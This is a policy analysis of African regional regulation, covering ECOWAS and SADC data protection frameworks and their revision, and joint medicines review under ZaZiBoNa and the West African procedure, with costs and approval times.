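Article 36 allows an organization to send personal data outside ECOWAS only if the receiving country protects privacy adequately, and the organization must inform its data protection authority first. Transfers within the bloc face no such test, so a Senegalese company could send customer records to a member state with no data protection law. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have such laws, but because they have left ECOWAS, they now count as outsiders under Article 36. Under Article 7, however, members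 of the West African monetary union are not third countries, and all three still belong to that union. The act therefore leaves unclear whether Article 36 applies when a bank in Abidjan sends data to its branch in Ouagadougou.

A state that breaks the ECOWAS data protection act can face a case before the ECOWAS Court of Justice, but the bloc has struggled to enforce its acts across its members, according to *RECs* (King'ori, 2024), a comparison of Africa's regional data frameworks. Agelebe (2020) argues in *Implementation of the ECOWAS Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection* that ECOWAS resembles a supranational body such as the European Union but lacks the institutional structure to make its laws enforceable in every member state.

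### The SADC Model Law

The SADC model law on data protection came out of HIPSSA, a project to harmonize technology policy in sub-Saharan Africa. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, launched the project in Addis Ababa in 2008 and ran it with European Union funding. The project produced texts on data protection, electronic transactions and cybercrime, the three subjects that the Malabo Convention later combined. SADC proposed the model law in 2012, and the published version dates from 2013.

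The SADC model law resembles the ECOWAS act in content because the drafters of both drew on the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive. It requires organizations to process data fairly and for a stated purpose, and to keep it secure. It gives people the right to see, correct and delete data about themselves. It also includes a chapter on enforcement and requires prior authorization for some kinds of processing.

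The ECOWAS act and the SADC model law differ mostly in their details. The ECOWAS act prohibits direct marketing without consent, while the SADC text only gives people a right to object to it. The SADC text defines genetic data and children, which the ECOWAS act does not, and lists gender as sensitive information. It is also stricter on transfers. An organization may not send data to another SADC country that has not adopted the model law unless it meets specific conditions. This gives governments a reason to adopt the text, because their companies could otherwise lose easy access to data from neighbouring countries. The incentive works only if the neighbours adopt the rule first, which a model law cannot require.

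There is little evidence that particular states used SADC's model law. AfricLaw's *International Privacy Day 2026* (2026) calls it non-binding but influential. King'ori names one country, South Africa, that looked to the model when writing its own rules. But the country's Law Reform Commission had published its proposals in 2009, three years before SADC proposed the model, and parliament passed the statute in 2013, so any influence the model had there came late in the process.

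Two other SADC members provide evidence against the model law's influence. The model law already defined biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, but King'ori found that Mauritius and Zambia both took their definition from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that replaced the 1995 directive.

### When members passed their laws

If the regional texts caused national legislation, states should have passed more laws after the texts appeared, and ECOWAS members, which had a duty to legislate, should have done so more often than SADC members. The table gives the year of each state's first general data protection law and separates laws passed before and after April 2016, when the European Union adopted the GDPR.

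| | ECOWAS (15 members until 2025) | SADC (16 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Regional text | 2010, binding | 2012, voluntary |
| Law older than the regional text | Cape Verde 2001, Burkina Faso 2004, Senegal 2008, Benin 2009 | Seychelles 2003, Mauritius 2004, Angola 2011, Lesotho 2011 |
| Law after the regional text but before the GDPR | Ghana 2012, Côte d'Ivoire 2013, Mali 2013 | South Africa 2013, Madagascar 2015 |
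| Law after the GDPR | Guinea 2016, Niger 2017, Togo 2019, Nigeria 2023 | Botswana 2018, Zambia 2021, Zimbabwe 2021, Eswatini 2022, Tanzania 2022, Democratic Republic of the Congo 2023, Malawi 2024 |
| No general law by 2024 | Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Sierra Leone | Comoros, Mozambique, Namibia |
| Share with a law | 11 of 15 (73%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |

Four states in each bloc had data laws before the regional texts, so the texts can't have caused those laws. Of the eleven ECOWAS members without a law in February 2010, seven had passed one by 2024. In SADC, nine of the twelve states without a law had done so. ECOWAS's share of members with laws fell to two thirds (eight of twelve) in 2025, when three states that had laws left the bloc.

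ECOWAS members legislated somewhat sooner than SADC members. Among states that legislated after their regional text, the median delay was six years in ECOWAS and nine in SADC. When states that never legislated are included, the typical delay was nine years in ECOWAS and ten in SADC, a difference of only one year despite ECOWAS's binding obligation.

Both texts look more effective when their regions are compared with the rest of Africa. In 2022, Cottier and Greenleaf counted data privacy laws in 11 of 15 ECOWAS states and 10 of 14 SADC states (they put Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in other groups). They counted laws in 8 of 15 states in central and east Africa, and in 4 of 12 in north and northeast Africa. Central African states had a model law much like SADC's, the East African Community had only a set of recommendations, and the main blocs in the north and northeast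 had no common data framework. So laws were more common in regions with more developed regional texts. But the northern and northeastern group includes Libya, Somalia and Sudan, where war would have delayed privacy laws whatever the region had adopted. The central African result is also hard to reconcile with a strong effect, because the model law there was nearly the same as SADC's.

Since then the rest of the continent has been catching up. *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020) reports that 32 of Africa's 55 countries had a data privacy law in April 2020. By April 2026 the number had reached 44, or 80%, according to *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The totals may be off by a few countries, since CIPIT counts 44 states with a law and seven without, but 54 African Union members.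 Even so, they put the continental share close to SADC's and above that of ECOWAS in 2024, although some ECOWAS members may have legislated since.

CIPIT also counts 37 countries with an operational data protection authority, so at least seven countries have a law that no working authority enforces. The number of such countries in each bloc is less certain than the number with laws, partly because authorities differ so much in kind. Abdulrauf, writing in Atuguba, Hennemann and colleagues' *African Data Protection Laws* (2024), notes that Eswatini and Zimbabwe made their existing communications regulators the data protection authority, which is permissible under a voluntary model but falls short of international standards on independence. Cottier and Greenleaf report that Madagascar's authority was established in August 2022, more than seven years after the law that provided for it. Nigeria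 set up a data protection bureau before it had a statute.

### European law and trade

Many governments had reasons unrelated to ECOWAS or SADC for passing a data protection law. Under both the 1995 directive and the GDPR, companies can send Europeans' personal data to a non-EU country more easily if the European Union considers that country's data protection adequate. A country that wants call centres, outsourced accounting or hotel bookings from Europe therefore benefits from a law similar to Europe's. South Africa's Law Reform Commission made this argument, writing that information privacy was an important trade issue and that adequate protection would secure the country's part in the future information market.

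Mailyn Fidler tested the trade explanation in another chapter of the same volume. She grouped African states by the legal steps they had taken on data protection and compared their median rank among the European Union's trading partners, where a lower number means more trade. States that had joined the Council of Europe's data protection convention ranked about 77th. States with a national law but no treaty signature ranked about 94th, states that had signed only the Malabo Convention about 107th, and states that had taken no legal step about 131st. This order fits the trade explanation, but it is only a correlation, and Fidler calls trade one of many possible variables. Countries that trade more with Europe also tend to have larger economies, more online businesses and more lawyers in government, any of which could lead to a data protection law.

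The timing in the table is also consistent with European influence, especially in SADC. Seven of the nine SADC states that legislated after the model law did so after the GDPR. Fidler found little growth in national laws immediately after any of the regional frameworks, apart from a rise in ECOWAS around 2012 and 2013.

Language separates the ECOWAS members that have a data protection law from those that don't even more sharply than trade does. All eight French-speaking members had a law by 2019. Of the seven English- and Portuguese-speaking members, only Cape Verde, Ghana and Nigeria had one by 2024. France passed its own law in 1978 and supported an association of French-speaking data protection authorities, which has promoted such laws since 2007. A shared language also makes laws easier to copy. Cottier and Greenleaf found the same French sentence on linking data files in the laws of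 Senegal, Mauritania, Benin, Guinea, the Republic of the Congo, Burkina Faso, Gabon and Algeria. Four of those eight countries have never been bound by the ECOWAS act.

Cottier and Greenleaf trace a line from the French law and the 1995 directive to Senegal's 2008 law, then to the ECOWAS act, and then to the Malabo Convention. A West African statute that resembles European law may therefore have taken its wording from the French law, Senegal's law or the ECOWAS act, and similar wording alone can't show which.

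The best evidence for a regional effect separate from trade with Europe is direct copying. Abdulrauf cites research that found provisions of the ECOWAS act "merely copied and pasted" into the laws of Guinea, Mali, Niger and Togo. All four countries legislated after 2010, and none is a major trading partner of Europe, so trade explains their laws less well. Guinea and Niger copied provisions without having signed the act. Small justice ministries with few privacy lawyers saved a good deal of work by starting from a finished text in their own language.

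Without the ECOWAS act, these governments might have copied Senegal's law instead, with very similar results. The act probably made their laws more alike and may have brought some forward by a few years. It is much harder to credit the act with the number of West African states that have a law, because SADC has an equal or better record without any obligation. There is no comparable evidence that southern African states copied SADC's model law, so the regional text explains even less of the spread of laws there.

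African governments made their own choice to adopt European-style data rules, even though Europe influenced them. Fidler argues that they did so for a political purpose, to protect a material benefit, and might choose differently if that benefit disappeared. On this view, a regional body can expect members to follow its text when doing so also serves their trade, and can expect little compliance otherwise.

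### Revising the ECOWAS act

By 2024 the act was fourteen years old and ECOWAS had never updated it. The European Union had replaced the directive behind the act, and newer national laws, such as Nigeria's, had gone further than the regional text. ECOWAS opened the revision on 15 July 2024 with a workshop in Abuja for ministries, data protection authorities, the African Union, the European Union and GIZ, Germany's development agency (ECOWAS, 2024). Officials then met online to review a preliminary draft presented by a consultancy, Groupe DPSE (ECOWAS, 2024). The public could comment through a survey from 9 October to 1 November, according to ECOWAS's consultation page.

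Government experts and data protection authorities approved the draft revised act in Accra on 18 and 19 November 2024. The European Union and Germany's development ministry supported the work, according to ECOWAS's *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act A/SA.1/01/10* (2024). At the meeting, Ghana's data protection commissioner, Patricia Adusei-Poku, urged delegates to ensure that the act reflected an authentic African perspective on privacy, which suggests concern about its European origins.

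The draft took another eighteen months to reach the ECOWAS Parliament, which gives opinions on such acts. Parliament voted for a favourable opinion on 15 May 2026, as allAfrica's *Ecowas Parliament Endorses Eliminating Roaming Charges* (2026) reported. The heads of state adopted the revised act in Lungi, Sierra Leone, on 19 July 2026, on the recommendation of the Council of Ministers. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2026) records the decision alongside new regional instruments on open data, roaming and cybersecurity.

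Francky Lukanda, a lawyer who writes for businesses in the region, set out the main changes in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework* (2026):

- Organizations must keep records of their processing, report personal data breaches and, in some cases, appoint a data protection officer. The 2010 act had none of these duties and relied mainly on declarations filed in advance.
- People gain rights similar to the GDPR's rights to erase their data and to move it from one service to another.
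- National authorities get stronger guarantees of independence and are to cooperate more closely, which could lead to joint investigations.
- Companies can use standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms that commit the recipient to protect the data, for transfers within ECOWAS. Transfers outside Africa face stricter safeguards.

The new transfer rules may solve the problem of the three former members. If the stricter safeguards apply only to transfers out of Africa, as Lukanda describes, they would no longer cover a transfer from Abidjan to Ouagadougou. Burkina Faso would still be outside the bloc, however, and its data protection authority would have no duty to cooperate.

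The revision took two years from the first workshop, and no member state had to ratify the result. A treaty is much harder to update, because an amendment usually binds only the states that accept it. Easier revision is an advantage of the ECOWAS method in a field where the technology changes quickly, although the bloc made no revisions for fourteen years.

National governments still have to implement the new text, and Lukanda expects them to do so. The states that copied the 2010 act and those that wrote their own versions now have statutes that lack the new duties. After 2010 the typical member took nine years to pass a law. The second round should be faster because most members now have an authority and a statute to amend, but the four without a law in 2024 were due to start from a longer and more demanding text than the one they had failed to implement.

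### SADC's data strategy

SADC has not made its model law binding or replaced it with a binding act. King’ori notes that the SADC Parliamentary Forum, a body of national legislators, began work on a more modern regional model law in 2020. In April 2026 SADC validated a regional data governance strategy, which covers privacy and the wider management of data. Validation means that officials and experts have approved a text. In ECOWAS it came twenty months before the heads of state adopted the revised act. Unlike a supplementary act, a strategy does not require governments to put anything into law.

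The strategy will depend on national officials to carry it out, and SADC has started by training them. The same month, Seychelles hosted a SADC forum with GIZ on putting data governance into practice, according to Seychelles Nation's *SADC Data Governance forum 2026* (2026). ITWeb Africa's *SADC puts spotlight on AI data governance* reported that a separate workshop in Harare, whose partners included the World Bank, dealt with harmonizing data policy so that countries can develop and adopt AI. The SADC Secretariat is also drafting a regional AI strategy and regulatory framework, according to ITWeb Africa's *Southern Africa advances AI governance*.

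Other African bodies are producing similar plans. Central African states validated a data governance framework in Brazzaville in October 2026, according to UNECA's *ECCAS validates regional data governance framework to advance digital integration* (2026). We Are Tech Africa's *African Privacy Regulators Target AI and Cybersecurity* reported that data protection authorities from 24 countries agreed a roadmap for harmonizing their rules by 2030. The roadmap has one advantage over the other plans, because the authorities that agreed it also apply the law.

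Several SADC countries run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Arnold (2026), in *Advancing Regional Regulatory Sandbox Cooperation for Data-Driven Growth in SADC*, found that most of these sandboxes focus on financial technology, that data protection authorities have little involvement in them, and that countries barely coordinate them across borders. A payments company that passes a test in one SADC country would probably have to repeat it in another.

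## Joint review of medicines in SADC and ECOWAS

Medicines regulators in SADC and ECOWAS assess medicines jointly to spare companies from repeating the same review in every country, though each country still makes its own decision. The two schemes have saved companies a good deal of paperwork, but it is much less clear that medicines reach patients sooner, because every national decision adds time after the joint assessment.

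### How ZaZiBoNa began

ZaZiBoNa's four founding regulators first met in Windhoek, Namibia, in October 2013. All four had too few assessors for the applications they received and struggled to keep the assessors they had. The heads of the regulators set up the scheme through memoranda of understanding rather than a treaty, and any regulator that wanted to join later had to sign one. Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2022) add in *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* that WHO's prequalification team, which checks medicines for international buyers, supported the launch.

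The founders did not need new legislation because joint review leaves every legal decision with the national regulators. SADC governments had also already committed, in Article 29 of the bloc's health protocol, to help one another harmonize the registration of medicines. The protocol dates from 1999 and took effect in 2004, according to *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*. The health ministers endorsed the scheme in 2014, and SADC absorbed it into a wider medicines project in 2015.

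All 16 SADC states take part. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* lists nine as active members, five as non-active members and two as observers. Active members must be able to assess applications and inspect factories. The nine are Botswana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The other states can still approve a product quickly by relying on reports that they did not help to write.

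Even the active members contribute very different amounts of work. In 2021 they had 239 assessors together, of whom 94 worked on ZaZiBoNa, according to figures Sithole and colleagues collected. Zimbabwe involved all 20 of its assessors, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had the most of any member, involved four of its 75.

### One application in southern Africa

Under the procedure that Sithole and colleagues describe, an application to sell a generic medicine (a copy of an existing one) in Botswana, Zambia and Zimbabwe goes through six steps.

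1. The company files with all three regulators at the same time and pays each one's fee. It must file in at least two countries to qualify for joint review. Four of the file's five parts are the same everywhere. The first part, with the forms and labels, differs by country.
2. One regulator acts as rapporteur and writes the first review. Another, the co-rapporteur, checks it. WHO also checks the quality of the reviews, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*.
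3. Assessors from the active members discuss the report together and agree on a single list of questions.
4. The national regulators send the questions to the company, because ZaZiBoNa has no legal authority of its own. The company prepares one set of answers for all three.
5. The assessors consider the answers and make a recommendation. Inspectors from several countries may also visit the factory together.
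6. Each regulator makes its own decision. The agreed limit is 90 working days, or about 126 calendar days.

ZaZiBoNa has no central office that receives applications. A company that hears nothing about its application has to ask each regulator separately. Some companies learn only months after filing that their application is in the joint procedure.

The procedure has changed somewhat since 2021. Botswana's regulator, BOMRA, now has a separate route for the last step, set out in its *Guideline on Submission of Applications for Registration of ZAZIBONA Collaborative Procedure* (2025). The company selects the ZaZiBoNa option on BOMRA's online portal and submits its forms, a cover letter and ZaZiBoNa's positive recommendation letter. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2026), told companies in February that it now relies on assessments from a "ZAZIBONA Centralised Procedure". The name suggests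 that the scheme has begun to accept some applications centrally, which regulators and companies had both asked for.

### One application in West Africa

ECOWAS started later than SADC and took a top-down approach. The West African Health Organisation (WAHO), the bloc's health agency, launched its programme in November 2017, after the heads of the 15 national regulators had formed a steering committee. Expert groups then wrote common guidelines, which the committee approved in February 2019. The programme still had no power to authorize medicines, and WAHO's *Regional Joint Assessment Procedure for Medicine Registration and Marketing Authorization* (2019) states that West Africa has no regional agency with a legal mandate to do so.

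A company applying for joint review in West Africa sends one file to one place, unlike in southern Africa. A national regulator acts as the coordinating authority for two years at a time, and Nigeria's regulator held the role in March 2023. The procedure covers priority products such as vaccines and medicines for malaria, HIV and tuberculosis. WAHO's *The ECOWAS Joint Assessment Procedure* gives the timetable for a file that needs one round of questions.

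| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The coordinating regulator checks that the file is complete, for a fee of $500 |
| 0 | It assigns the file to assessors |
| 45 | First technical evaluation, with a draft report and questions |
| 66 | First joint evaluation by the region's experts, with technical partners such as WHO |
| 101 to 152 | Second round of evaluation and the final report |
| 182 | The steering committee validates the report |
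| 196 | WAHO issues its recommendation |
| Up to two years later | The company applies to the national regulators |
| 60 days after that | Each national regulator should have granted its authorization |

A file that raises no questions should take 133 days. The regional procedure should take 60 days for products that WHO or a strict foreign regulator has already approved.

The 196 days exclude the company's time to answer questions, which can be up to 60 days after the first joint evaluation. With the national step, the whole process therefore takes about 316 days plus the initial check, if the company applies in each country immediately. The national period starts only when the company applies. The recommendation lapses after two years, and WAHO does not renew it.

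Under the 2019 text, regulators "will grant" authorization after a joint acceptance, but each country's own committee still considers the report and makes the final decision. The committee has 30 days to meet, and the regulator has another 30 to notify the company. The procedure sets no penalty for regulators that miss these deadlines.

Companies that apply through ECOWAS also take a risk that they don't face in SADC. Some told researchers that once the regional experts reject a product, the company can no longer seek registration country by country, so one bad review could keep the product out of the whole region. A cautious company might prefer to apply first in the one or two countries that matter most to its sales.

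### How many products went through

ZaZiBoNa's assessors had reviewed 333 applications by December 2021. The median time to a recommendation was 12 months, compared with a target of nine months that included the time companies take to reply. Foreign makers of generics submitted 94% of the applications, companies with new medicines 5%, and the region's manufacturers 1%.

At its tenth anniversary in October 2023, SADC put the total at over 350 products in 44 sessions, more than any other regional scheme in Africa. If both counts are right, the scheme was by then adding very few new products, down from an average of about 40 a year until 2021. That year, four of the nine active regulators complained of low or falling numbers of applications. The sessions have continued, and Botswana hosted the 52nd in May 2025 (BOMRA, *Botswana Hosts 52nd ZaZiBoNa Product Assessment Meeting to Advance Regulatory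 Collaboration*, 2025).

National regulators review far more medicines alone than they do jointly. Tanzania received 858 applications for generics in 2019, more than twice the number ZaZiBoNa reviewed in its first eight years. In Zimbabwe, a founding member whose assessors all take part in the scheme, ZaZiBoNa accounted for 11% of registrations in 2017, 4% in 2018 and 11% in 2019.

The West African procedure has handled far fewer applications. It received 22 between 2018 and April 2022, fewer than its organizers expected, according to Tchamdja, Ossei Agyeman Yeboah and colleagues in *ECOWAS Joint Assessment Procedure*. *Assessment of the effectiveness and efficiency of the economic community* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2023) later surveyed all ten companies that had used the procedure and counted 20 submissions. Eight had received a recommendation, the experts had deferred three,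 and nine had got no further than screening. Eight recommendations in about five years is very few for a programme that needed seven expert groups to prepare its rules.

To find out why so few companies applied, Tchamdja and colleagues sent a questionnaire to more than 250 manufacturers in August and September 2022 and received 60 replies. Of those, 49 had heard of the procedure, so ignorance does not seem to be the main problem, although companies that knew about it were probably more likely to reply. Respondents complained of long regional and national delays, the application fee, and national regulators that demanded different numbers of product samples. Two of the researchers worked for WAHO and two for the Gates Foundation, one of the programme's partners, but the team still concluded that the procedure was missing its own deadlines and recommended that WAHO track and publish its timings.

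### Whether approvals became faster

Four surveys asked the people involved whether joint review had shortened the time to approval.

| Survey | Respondents | Said approvals were faster |
|---|---|---|
| SADC regulators, August 2021 | All 9 active members | 2 of 9 |
| SADC companies, September 2021 | 19 of 23 applicants | 14 of 19 |
| ECOWAS regulators, January to June 2022 | All 7 active members | Some |
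| ECOWAS companies, October 2022 to January 2023 | All 10 applicants | 3 of 10 |

*Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) reports the company survey in SADC, and *Assessment of the effectiveness and efficiency of the West Africa medicines regulatory* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues) reports the ECOWAS regulators' answers. All four surveys used versions of the same questionnaire, so their answers are roughly comparable.

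People who run these schemes wrote the evaluations. Sithole and Mahlangu worked at Zimbabwe's regulator, and a Gates Foundation grant supported the company survey. Owusu-Asante and Darko worked at Ghana's regulator, and Darko now heads the African Medicines Agency. In the regulator surveys, each authority reported on its own work, and its head approved the answers. Because these respondents had reason to be generous, the result of two out of nine is more believable than a very favorable one would have been.

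The SADC companies were more positive. Fourteen of the 19 said that the scheme as a whole had shortened approvals, but only 11 said it was better than the individual countries' own procedures. Some remarked that a few countries had become about as fast by themselves. The sample included only companies that had used ZaZiBoNa.

The respondents agreed much more readily on other benefits. All nine SADC regulators said that the scheme had trained their assessors and given them a place to exchange information. By its tenth anniversary, ZaZiBoNa had trained over 150 staff from national regulators. Sixteen of the 19 companies valued receiving one list of questions from several countries, and 15 said that more medicines had become available. Only two regulators and two companies thought that prices had fallen. Companies save on paperwork but have not passed on much of the saving, which deserves more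 study.

Ten of the 19 companies in SADC said they had little motivation to use ZaZiBoNa because individual countries would now rely on an approval from a strict foreign regulator or from another SADC country. This route was quicker, according to the approval times that regulators reported for 2020. Generics that already had WHO prequalification took an average of 53 days in Zambia, compared with 214 for generics in general. The averages were 83 and 202 days in Tanzania, and 118 and 398 in Mozambique. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2021) reports these times from a survey of six of the nine active members.

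### What a joint review costs

Whether joint review is worth the effort depends on a few quantities, and the same sums would apply to states that wanted to evaluate an AI model together. Let *n* be the number of countries and *c* the cost of one full national review. Separate reviews then cost

*n* × *c*

A joint review has its own cost, *C*, and each country still has to make a smaller check of its own, at a cost of *r*. The total is

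*C* + *n* × *r*

Joint review costs less than separate national reviews when *n* > *C* / (*c* − *r*), where *n* is the number of participating countries, *C* is the cost of the joint work, *c* is the cost of a full review by one country, and *r* is the cost of a check by one country. Each country that joins saves *c* − *r*, so enough countries must join for their combined savings to exceed *C*.

South Africa provides realistic values for *c* and *r*. Its regulator took over a backlog of about 16,000 applications in 2018 and cleared it partly through reliance, using unredacted reports from regulators such as the European Medicines Agency. *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the assessors' hours and pay for 137 generics from that backlog. The median full review took 84.7 hours and cost $4,602,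 compared with 24.6 hours and $855 for the median review that relied on another regulator's report.

Two of the researchers worked for the regulator, but their data are hours and payment claims, which are better evidence than opinions about one's own scheme. Their total saving of $277,413 is the cost of 85 full reviews minus the cost of 103 reliance reviews of different products, so it is not what the regulator saved on any set of applications. The medians are more useful, though they cover only the review of manufacturing quality and of whether the generic behaves like the original in the body, and leave out rent, management and laboratories.

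*Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost, *C*, of $2,768 per ZaZiBoNa recommendation. This review of 19 publications does not state what the sum includes. The figure probably comes from *Evaluation of the implementation and the associated operating costs* (Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman, 2025), and the words "operating costs" suggest that it covers meetings and coordination. It may leave out the salaries that home regulators pay the assessors. Sakhile Dube-Mwedzi, ZaZiBoNa's coordinator, appears to be the paper's first author, so this appears to be the scheme's own estimate of its costs.

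A cautious estimate of *C* adds the price of one full review, $4,602, for the rapporteur and co-rapporteur. The South African figure already includes a second reviewer where there was one. That makes *C* $7,370, and the comparison looks like this:

| Countries | Separate reviews | Joint review and national checks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9,204 | $9,080 | 1% |
| 4 | $18,408 | $10,790 | 41% |
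| 9 | $41,418 | $15,065 | 64% |

A ZaZiBoNa joint review needs at least two countries, and with only two it costs barely less than separate national reviews. With all nine active members, it costs a little over a third as much as separate reviews. If the $2,768 already covers the assessors' time, the saving for nine countries rises to 75%.

These savings depend on the national check staying small. With four countries, joint review stops saving money once the check costs more than about $2,760, which is 60% of a full review, so a regulator that reads the whole file again would eliminate the savings. Several practices make the check larger. South Africa is the only ZaZiBoNa member that requires a set of laboratory comparisons between the new product and one that a strict regulator has approved. Labelling rules differ between countries, and eight of the nine regulators said this was difficult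 for companies. Five also said that manufacturers do not always send the same file everywhere, so somebody has to check that the product under review is the one that the joint report describes.

### How a slow national step cancels the gain

A medicine that goes through joint review becomes legal to sell in a country only after a further national step. The country gains if the two steps together take less time than its own procedure would have. The comparison behind ZaZiBoNa's reported success doesn't test this. Sithole and colleagues compare its 12 months with approval times of over 650 days in some member countries, but the 12 months cover only the time to a recommendation, while the 650 days run until the medicine can be sold.

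The comparison changes when the 126 days agreed for the national decision are added to ZaZiBoNa's median of 365 days, for a total of 491. The table shows this total beside the average time each of six regulators took to approve generics in 2020.

| Country | National approval time, 2020 | Effect of joint review with a national step on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 696 days | 205 days faster |
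| South Africa | 683 days | 192 days faster |
| Mozambique | 398 days | 93 days slower |
| Zambia | 214 days | 277 days slower |
| Tanzania | 202 days | 289 days slower |
| Namibia | 158 days | 333 days slower |

Only two of the six countries would gain. This matches the regulators' survey, in which two of nine said approvals were faster, although the answers do not show which two.

In Zimbabwe, the joint route would save no time if the national step after the year-long joint review took 331 days instead of 126. In Mozambique, the joint route would be slower than the country's own procedure if the national step took more than 33 days. In Tanzania and Zambia, the joint route is slower however short the national step is, because their own procedures take less time than the joint review alone.

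The table's figures are only roughly comparable. They mix a median with averages, and ZaZiBoNa's figure covers eight years while the national figures cover one. South Africa's average excludes the backlog. Namibia's average of 158 days is based on 46 approvals. A year earlier its average was 890 days, and joint review would have been faster by more than a year. The national step also does not have to wait for the joint review to finish. Under the original procedure, each regulator has the application from the start, so it could check labels and local requirements during the joint review. The total time would then be shorter than the sum of the joint and national review times.

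National steps often run late. Of the 19 SADC companies, 14 complained that countries took different amounts of time to act on a recommendation, and some said that countries missed the limit of 90 working days. Companies had nobody above the national regulator to complain to. Regulators also set themselves different targets for verifying a product that another body had already assessed. In the 2021 comparison, four of the six allowed 90 days, while Namibia allowed 270.

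The reasons are mostly practical. National expert committees may meet rarely or unpredictably, and eight of the nine SADC regulators said they lacked the staff to handle ZaZiBoNa files. In West Africa, regulators reported that their own agencies did not always count joint reviews as official work to be done in office hours, so an assessor with a full national workload will get to the regional file last.

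The East African Community runs the oldest of the joint schemes and has the clearest numbers. Niyibizi and colleagues report that its median joint review time fell from 553 days to 259. But the national step that followed took about seven months against a target of three, which cancelled roughly two fifths of the time saved.

Some products never reach the market. Niyibizi and colleagues count 152 registered products out of 235 in ZaZiBoNa, so about a third have no registration. Assessors may have turned down some of these, and companies may have lost interest in others. For the rest, the joint review produced a report but did not lead to registration.

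Joint review can still help a country whose own procedure is quick, because it can bring in products that companies would not have submitted there. Companies favour markets with more sales, and in 2019 Namibia received 132 applications for generics while Tanzania received 858. If a company can use its Tanzanian file in Namibia too, it pays only Namibia's fee and the cost of a set of labels. Some companies said that the harmonized product had made small markets worth supplying. Getting a medicine after 491 days is better than never getting it, but a comparison of approval times does not capture this benefit.

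### What regulators and companies want changed

Eight of the nine SADC regulators and 15 of the 19 companies chose a central regional unit that would receive applications, assign the work, divide the fees among the countries and track progress. Such a unit could tell a company which national regulator is holding up its product, but it would not make that regulator decide faster.

All nine regulators also favoured a SADC medicines authority, if the law allowed one, as did 15 of the companies. The regulators' support is surprising, since such an authority might take over part of their work. But answering a questionnaire committed them to little, and parliaments would have to change the law in every country. Three companies opposed the idea, some because they expected another authority to raise the cost of the whole process.

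WAHO chose a smaller remedy. Tchamdja and colleagues write that it now contacts national regulators after a company reports that it has filed, and presses them for a decision. It also planned to link recommended products to public purchasing in 2024, so that governments would prefer them when buying medicines. That plan directly addresses the low uptake, because a company that expects an order has a reason to put up with a slow procedure.

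### Who pays

Donors have paid for much of the joint work. The European Union and Germany fund the SADC programme that supported ZaZiBoNa's recent work, and the Gates Foundation is another funder. In West Africa, WHO and the Swiss regulator lend experts, and the Gates Foundation is a partner. The member regulators have contributed money to ZaZiBoNa from the start, but only three of the 19 companies thought this made its finances sustainable. Five of the 19 publications that Niyibizi and colleagues reviewed named dependence on donors as an obstacle.

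Six southern African countries created a joint procedure for animal medicines, the veterinary counterpart of ZaZiBoNa, and opened it for a pilot in 2022. SADC ministers endorsed it politically in 2023, but it then stalled. It had no outside funding, and the regulators had no assessors to spare and no money to bring them together. *Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that the procedure has since resumed, and attributes the slow start to the lack of a paid coordinator, which the veterinary schemes in West and East Africa had.

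Fees could fund joint review, but a central unit that collected them would have to hand most of them back or face opposition from the national regulators whose budgets it reduced. In SADC, the company pays each country in which it files, and the joint review scheme charges no fee of its own. This suits the national regulators, many of which depend on fees. Uganda's, Kenya's and Zambia's get 95% or more of their income from them, according to Danks and colleagues. Of the ten African regulators in that comparison, only Zambia's charged a different fee for a review that relied on somebody else's work. The others charged the same as for a full review and kept the money they saved.

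Companies may be willing to pay more for faster reviews. Danks and colleagues asked 33 industry professionals whether their companies would consider higher fees for reliance reviews that got products to market sooner, and 25 said yes. Two thirds also wanted a credit towards future applications when a regulator missed its deadline. Regulators would then lose money for being late, which does not happen under any of the present schemes.

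WAHO charges a regional fee for evaluations. As of March 2023, it was $8,000 for companies from West Africa, $10,000 for those from elsewhere in Africa, and $12,000 for those from outside the continent, plus a screening fee. The evaluation fee covers the assessment and the factory inspection. It is low for a market of 15 countries, the region's size at the time, though some manufacturers called it high.

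With so few applicants, the fees cannot support the programme. Charging the highest rate for all 22 applications up to April 2022 would have raised $275,000 over more than four years. The procedure includes four joint sessions a year with experts from seven countries, factory inspections and a secretariat. Without enough money, the programme struggles to meet its deadlines, and missed deadlines discourage companies from applying, which reduces fee income further.

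ECOWAS funds its institutions, including the West African Health Organisation (WAHO), mainly through a 0.5% community levy on goods that members import from outside the bloc. National customs offices collect the levy, and governments are supposed to pass it on. Some have withheld the money, so WAHO cannot rely on it when planning joint review sessions.

The departure of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger has made matters worse. ECOWAS lost three contributors to the levy, and Burkina Faso was one of only seven countries whose regulators took part in the joint assessments. It provided eight of the 28 assessors the seven countries assigned to the programme in 2022, more than Ghana or Nigeria, the two members that had reached WHO maturity level 3. WAHO's address was also in Burkina Faso, in Bobo-Dioulasso.

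## The African Medicines Agency: powers, funding and uneven national regulators

The joint reviews in southern and West Africa depend on assessors whom national regulators can spare and on donors who may stop paying. The African Medicines Agency is more firmly established. Its treaty gives it legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. It also has a headquarters, a Director General and a staff. But national regulators still decide on every medicine, so the agency's value depends on whether they use its work.
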